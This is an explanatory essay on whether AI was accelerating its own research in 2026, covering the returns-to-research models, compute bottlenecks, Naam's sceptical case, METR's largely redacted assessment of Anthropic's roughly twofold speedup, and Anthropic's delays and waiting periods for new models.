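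An AI's ability to do research matters more for an intelligence explosion than its ability to build apps. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome.

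Two cases can't establish a success rate, and researchers may judge work harshly when it approaches their question differently. But as in METR's judgement tasks and OpenAI's records, the agents did best when someone had already decided what a good result would look like. Agents that can do all the engineering for a paper would still save a researcher months, and the next attempt would build on that ability.

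### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) offers the fullest case that even very capable AI would change the world slowly. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They distinguish four stages:

1. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model.
2. Companies build products that use it.
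3. People and firms decide to adopt the products.
4. Organisations, laws and habits change until the technology is part of ordinary life.

Benchmarks mostly measure the first stage, and each later stage has its own delays. For example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came some decades later, once they had given each machine its own motor, rearranged the whole factory around the flow of work, and trained workers and managers in new ways.

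Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program that the company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in Epic's own tests, but when researchers checked it at a hospital, it missed two thirds of the cases and raised many false alarms. Hospitals learned this only by using the program, and they can gain that kind of experience only as fast as their staff treat patients.

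They also think it is easy to overestimate how much people use AI. About 40 per cent of American adults had tried generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out, but people used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working time. That figure is now more than two years old and predates reasoning models and capable agents.

The best reply is that an intelligence explosion needs only a few AI companies to adopt their own products, not hospitals or factories, and those companies have done so very quickly. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of computing a day at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR has estimated that AI-assisted research accounts for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace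 of progress. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay the effects on the economy but wouldn't stop the companies from improving their models.

Optimists add that the comparison with electricity may fail once AI is good enough. Factories had to be rearranged to make full use of electric motors, but an agent with the skills of a good employee could use a firm's existing software, read its files and ask colleagues when something was unclear, so the firm would have to change much less. Firms that refused to change could lose business to new ones that relied on agents from the start.

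This reply assumes abilities that agents don't currently have. An employee who finished a third of four-hour tasks alone and learned nothing lasting from the rest would need a lot of supervision, and firms would have to reorganise to provide it. Some delays would remain however capable agents were. Clinical trials would still take time, power lines would still need permission from the people whose land they cross, and courts would still have to decide who pays when an agent makes a costly mistake.

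In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with Kokotajlo's team, which expected superintelligence far sooner. The two groups agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology as long as it fell well short of people, but that really strong AGI would not if it were built and deployed in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades therefore depends both on institutions changing slowly and on AI's weaknesses in judgement and reliability lasting for years. However, agents' success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October.

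## July to December 2026: is AI already speeding up its own development?

"We're now, like, in the singularity," Sam Altman said on a podcast released on 25 July 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI can now improve itself, and that the resulting progress may be hard to control. Altman gave no measurements. His 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* is more precise. It said that the takeoff had started and described scientists using AI to speed up AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but added that this was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without help. Elon Musk used the word even more loosely in January 2026, when he posted "We have entered the Singularity" in reply to a software founder who was pleased with how many coding projects he had finished over Christmas.

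Neither man was describing the singularity of Good or Vinge. Good's loop begins with a machine that can take over the design of machines, and OpenAI doesn't claim to have one. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, 20 months after Altman spoke. The weaker claim that AI already speeds up AI research is much harder to dismiss. If it does, the dispute is about how large the speedup is and whether it will grow or fade.

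### When does the loop sustain itself?

Economists and forecasters usually work with one number, the returns to research, written *r*. It is the number of doublings of software efficiency that come from one doubling of all the research effort spent so far. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that software twice as efficient does twice as much research per day. The time each doubling takes then follows in four steps:

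1. To double efficiency once, total research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. The next doubling needs the same proportional growth from a starting point 2^(1/*r*) times as high, so it needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new work.
3. The software doing that work is now twice as efficient, so it works twice as fast.
4. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

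The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Returns to research | Each doubling takes | Gain after three years | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 64-fold | 3.3 years |
| *r* = 1 | As long as the last | 8-fold | 10 years |
| *r* = 0.5 | Twice as long as the last | 4-fold | About 1,000 years |

With *r* = 2, infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months, which is the hyperbolic growth that an intelligence explosion requires. With *r* = 1, growth is exponential. With *r* = 0.5, AI improves by only the same amount each year, even if it does all of its own research. Growth is hyperbolic only when *r* is above 1, and *r* can stay above 1 even as ideas get harder to find.

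Measuring *r* is difficult because it is a ratio of two uncertain quantities. If algorithms get three times as efficient each year, which is about 1.6 doublings, and total research effort doubles, *r* is about 1.6 and the feedback loop accelerates. If effort instead quadruples each year, *r* is about 0.8 and the loop slows down. The 60-fold estimate of yearly algorithmic progress would put *r* well above 1 in both cases. If part of the measured progress came from larger training runs, as Gundlach's team found, dividing all of it by research effort overestimates *r*.

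In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, so growth speeds up only gradually at first. At 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last. The range fairly summarizes the evidence, but it includes both runaway growth and a rapid fade, so it doesn't settle which to expect.

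The model also leaves out the time it takes to train an AI system. If *r* = 2 and the first doubling takes twelve months, the fifth takes three months and the seventh takes six weeks. A large training run alone can last three months. Once doublings are shorter than that, the gains would have to come from changes that don't require training a new system from scratch, and nobody knows how many such changes there are.

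### Can researchers replace chips?

The biggest omission is compute for experiments. An AI company's researchers spend much of their time waiting for results, so a million tireless copies of a good researcher might spend most of their time waiting to use the same chips.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a lab depends equally on researchers and chips, and it gets 100 times as many researchers but no more chips. If the elasticity is 1, its output rises tenfold. If it is 0.5, output doesn't quite double, and even an infinite number of researchers would only double it. If it is near zero, the extra researchers add almost nothing. If it is above 1, researchers can make up for the missing chips, and the loop can keep running on software alone.

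Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this number in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chips had become much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. The more easily a firm can substitute chips for researchers, the more chips per researcher it should buy in response. The companies had bought far more, which gave an elasticity of 2.58. This means that if the relative price of compute halves, firms use about six times as much of it for each researcher. In the example above, 100 times as many researchers would raise output about 35-fold.

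Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption: that research might depend more on how many experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its best models than on its total amount of calculation. Those models have grown so much that each such experiment has become more expensive, even as calculation got cheaper. With this measure, the elasticity was −0.10, which is effectively zero, and the loop would stall for lack of chips.

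Both estimates cover the same four companies over the same decade, which is too little data to choose between them. The choice therefore depends on how well small experiments predict results at full scale. Scaling laws suggest that they often predict them well. But the transformer's advantage grew with compute, which suggests that some of the most valuable discoveries would look unimpressive in a small test. AI agents could also get more out of each experiment by choosing and designing it better, but this depends on research judgement, where the agents in recent tests were weakest.

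In July 2026, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote a note for METR on a new paper that models whether these feedback effects could become strong enough to make the acceleration self-sustaining.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Naam (2026) made the most detailed sceptical case of the autumn in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest essay on the economist Noah Smith's blog. Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, and expects progress that would be extremely fast for almost any other technology. But he calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away".

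In Yudkowsky's chain reaction, a loop five to ten times too weak to sustain itself means each improvement triggers only 0.1 to 0.2 of another, so the whole chain adds just 11 to 25 per cent to the original improvement. AI would be a useful research tool, but its effect would die away unless people kept supplying new chips and ideas.

Naam also argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain it. People on both sides often overlook that a lab could therefore use many AI agents while progress continues at a steady rate.

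The public data looked like that until November. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale by estimating how hard each test is and how able each model is, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, against a trend of 14 since September 2024, which is little sign of a takeoff.

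Progress had also accelerated earlier, when reasoning models arrived. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. But researchers had invented reasoning models through ordinary research, so this was not evidence that AI was speeding up its own development.

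Naam's estimate also calls for caution. He says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data are badly needed. His argument combines uncertain estimates of how much AI adds to research, how much research adds to AI, and how fast the problems get harder, and a factor-of-two error in each could remove most of the gap. Smith, who published the essay, remained agnostic and doubted that the answer mattered much in practice, since he expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" with or without an explosion.

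### What Anthropic reported about itself

Anthropic had been publishing figures on its own automation since the spring. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer was producing eight times as much code per day as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time on the company's hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

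These figures are self-reported, and nobody has audited them. They also describe parts of the work that are easy to count. If writing code takes a third of a researcher's week and AI reduces that to zero, the researcher gets 1.5 times as much done, however many lines of code the AI writes. The 52-fold speedup is for a test program with a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic's real training code is presumably much closer to its limit already.

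In September the company published a broader measure, estimating that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Benjamin Todd extrapolated that Claude would lead most of this work by mid-2027 and perhaps nearly all of it by the end of that year. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. People are also likely to start with the tasks that are easiest to hand over, so the last quarter of the work may take much longer to hand over than the first.

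Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. Anthropic had suggested in the spring that Mythos made its technical employees about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, taken literally, this would mean the company would be as happy with Mythos as with no AI and employees who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood thought this very unlikely. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. In METR's own earlier trial, developers felt faster while AI was slowing them down.

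In its new risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It was less confident in this judgement than before, because its best tests had become so easy that they could no longer register further improvement.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic let METR examine its internal data to check whether AI was speeding up the company's AI research. METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people did the work from 12 August to 29 October. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on AI agents and internal forecasts. METR also held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. No outside group had seen so much of how a leading AI company does its research. METR published the results on 5 November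 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that they have risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Including unreleased models changes the estimate considerably. METR had scores for three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5, which did not include the newest models, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster, concluded that people who see only public models will miss the acceleration.

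The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, since it takes the method for granted. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two further results:

- Under other reasonable ways of analysing the scores, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times.
- When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 times.

If the figure were 1.1, there would be hardly anything to explain. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

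A third possibility is that Anthropic was partly catching up. The public index tracks the best model from any company, so one firm can double its pace and close a gap while the frontier moves at its usual speed. This would help reconcile METR's figure with the steady public trend. Delayed releases would also help, since the index can't include unreleased models.

METR's own conclusion is less precise than the 1.9 figure. Most of the staff who worked on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The index consists mostly of tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning works best, and METR is unsure how far the result extends to vaguer work. The ratio may also depend on the scale, since "twice as fast" means twice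 as many points per year.

METR had not expected this. Its researchers reasoned that research has diminishing returns and that much progress comes from compute, so a marked acceleration would require a remarkable increase in something else. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, published by uncutnews, includes this passage in a German translation of the report.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI?

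A faster pace could have ordinary causes. When Mythos Preview came out, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* noted that the model seemed to belong to a new and larger class. If the jump came only from Anthropic using more compute than its trend implied, it would be temporary. But METR is confident that growth in training compute had not sped up, which counts against this explanation for the year as a whole. Rodriguez adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

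METR guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but stresses how uncertain this is. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80 per cent is a share of the increase in speed. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI the pace would be 1.18, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the figure for all developers is more accurate, the same calculation gives only 1.3.

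The interviews and surveys also suggested a speed-up, but much less precisely. In informal Slack polls, employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before. METR regards these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and individual output isn't a measure of the company's progress. If a 12-fold gain in labour produced only a 1.6-fold gain in pace, each doubling of labour would speed up progress by about 14 per cent, which is surprisingly little. Either employees greatly overestimate their gains, or compute limits the research about as severely as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests. Both are probably true to some extent.

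People still direct the work. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers spoke of "signs of life". In the model of the loop, however, AI does everything. If people still do a fifth of the work at their usual speed, research can go at most five times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. A runaway speed-up would require people's share of the work to keep shrinking.

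METR saw no evidence that a lack of ideas, data, or compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. Doubters should be troubled most by this finding, because bottlenecks are central to the arguments of Chollet, Thorstad and Naam. But METR is not confident about it, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. A year is also short compared with the time it takes to build a chip factory.

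### Most of the evidence is secret

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed this material and how much its own conclusions depended on it, but not what the material was. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

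Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He wrote that he shared many of METR's conclusions, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

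His explanation is plausible. Even so, outsiders can challenge the 1.9, since METR describes how it got that figure, but not the 80 per cent or the missing bottlenecks, which are what matter for an explosion. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, which it mostly used to analyse the data. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company during this period, and had a colleague without that conflict review the work. It also admitted that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. None of this suggests that METR was dishonest, but its conclusions are one group's reading of evidence that had, in METR's own words, "multiple plausible interpretations".

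Anthropic had reasons both to overstate and to understate the speedup. It was about to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress impresses investors. But it had also committed to extra safety measures once its research sped up enough, which gave it a reason to report a smaller number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's August risk report was less reassuring than the public one. In private, Anthropic considered it plausible that the speedup exceeded a factor of two, and METR calculated from one of the leading indicators in the private version that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

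### Twice as fast is not yet a runaway

Even if METR is right about everything, a doubled pace could lead to two quite different futures, and a simple version of the research model shows why.

Suppose research effort has been doubling every year and progress has been steady. AI then doubles that effort overnight, after which effort goes on growing at its old rate. Progress is immediately twice as fast. But past research also accumulates faster, so the easy discoveries run out sooner and each further gain takes more work. Half of the extra speed is gone after about seven months, and nine tenths after two and a half years. This happens whatever the value of *r*, because AI boosts research effort only once.

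AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the pace at double, and the pace will rise further only if that contribution grows faster than the problems get harder. At Anthropic it has evidently been growing, since the company had better models every few months and used them more. That growth could continue for some time as AI takes over more research tasks, even if *r* is below 1. The real test would come once few tasks are left to automate. An acceleration observed while automation is still spreading is therefore weak evidence of what happens when automation is complete, which is what the doubters' strongest arguments are about.

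Still, by November AI's effect on AI research had probably shown up in at least one company's measure of progress. This weakens a common form of doubt, that the effect is too small to show up in any such measure, which was still a reasonable position in September. If AI already makes progress 1.6 times as fast, it adds 60 per cent, considerably more than the 11 to 25 per cent in the chain-reaction version of Naam's estimate. The two figures measure different things, since a research tool can give a large one-time boost without triggering much further improvement, but a feedback loop as weak as that estimate implies now looks less likely.

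### How people reacted

METR's report persuaded some researchers that they had been too cautious. In his commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz changed his own view only slightly, because he had already assumed as much. He reads METR's figure as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that the rate of acceleration will keep increasing, which one year of faster progress can't establish. Greenblatt's upper figure also matches the speedup implied by METR's data when other developers are included, so his forecast may not have been as wrong as it first seemed.

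According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has drawn a line at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Before reaching it, the company plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor what happens inside its own development work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not speaking for it, concluded from the report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already passed the early warning threshold.

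Whether Cotra is right depends partly on whether one counts the total pace or only the part that AI causes. The total pace of 1.9 is effectively two, given the uncertainty, but AI's part is only about 1.6 on METR's central guesses. The threshold is not much of a warning system if whether a company has crossed it depends on how one divides up an uncertain estimate. Judging this will get harder as the benchmarks saturate.

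By late November Anthropic had become more alarmed. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) links to a TechCrunch story in which Anthropic warns that it is very close to recursive self-improvement. The Marketplace piece also quotes Rachel Steratore of the research institute RAND, who thinks now is the time to prepare. On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei published the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI isn't yet able to create the next generation of AI by itself, but that it might be before long.

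Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, and it wants Congress to require every leading lab to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic knows the original date, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay is real. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed in October.

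The waiting periods would matter far more in a runaway than they do now. A 14-day wait adds little delay when new generations arrive every few months. If doublings took weeks, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations of models a year, however good the software became at improving itself.
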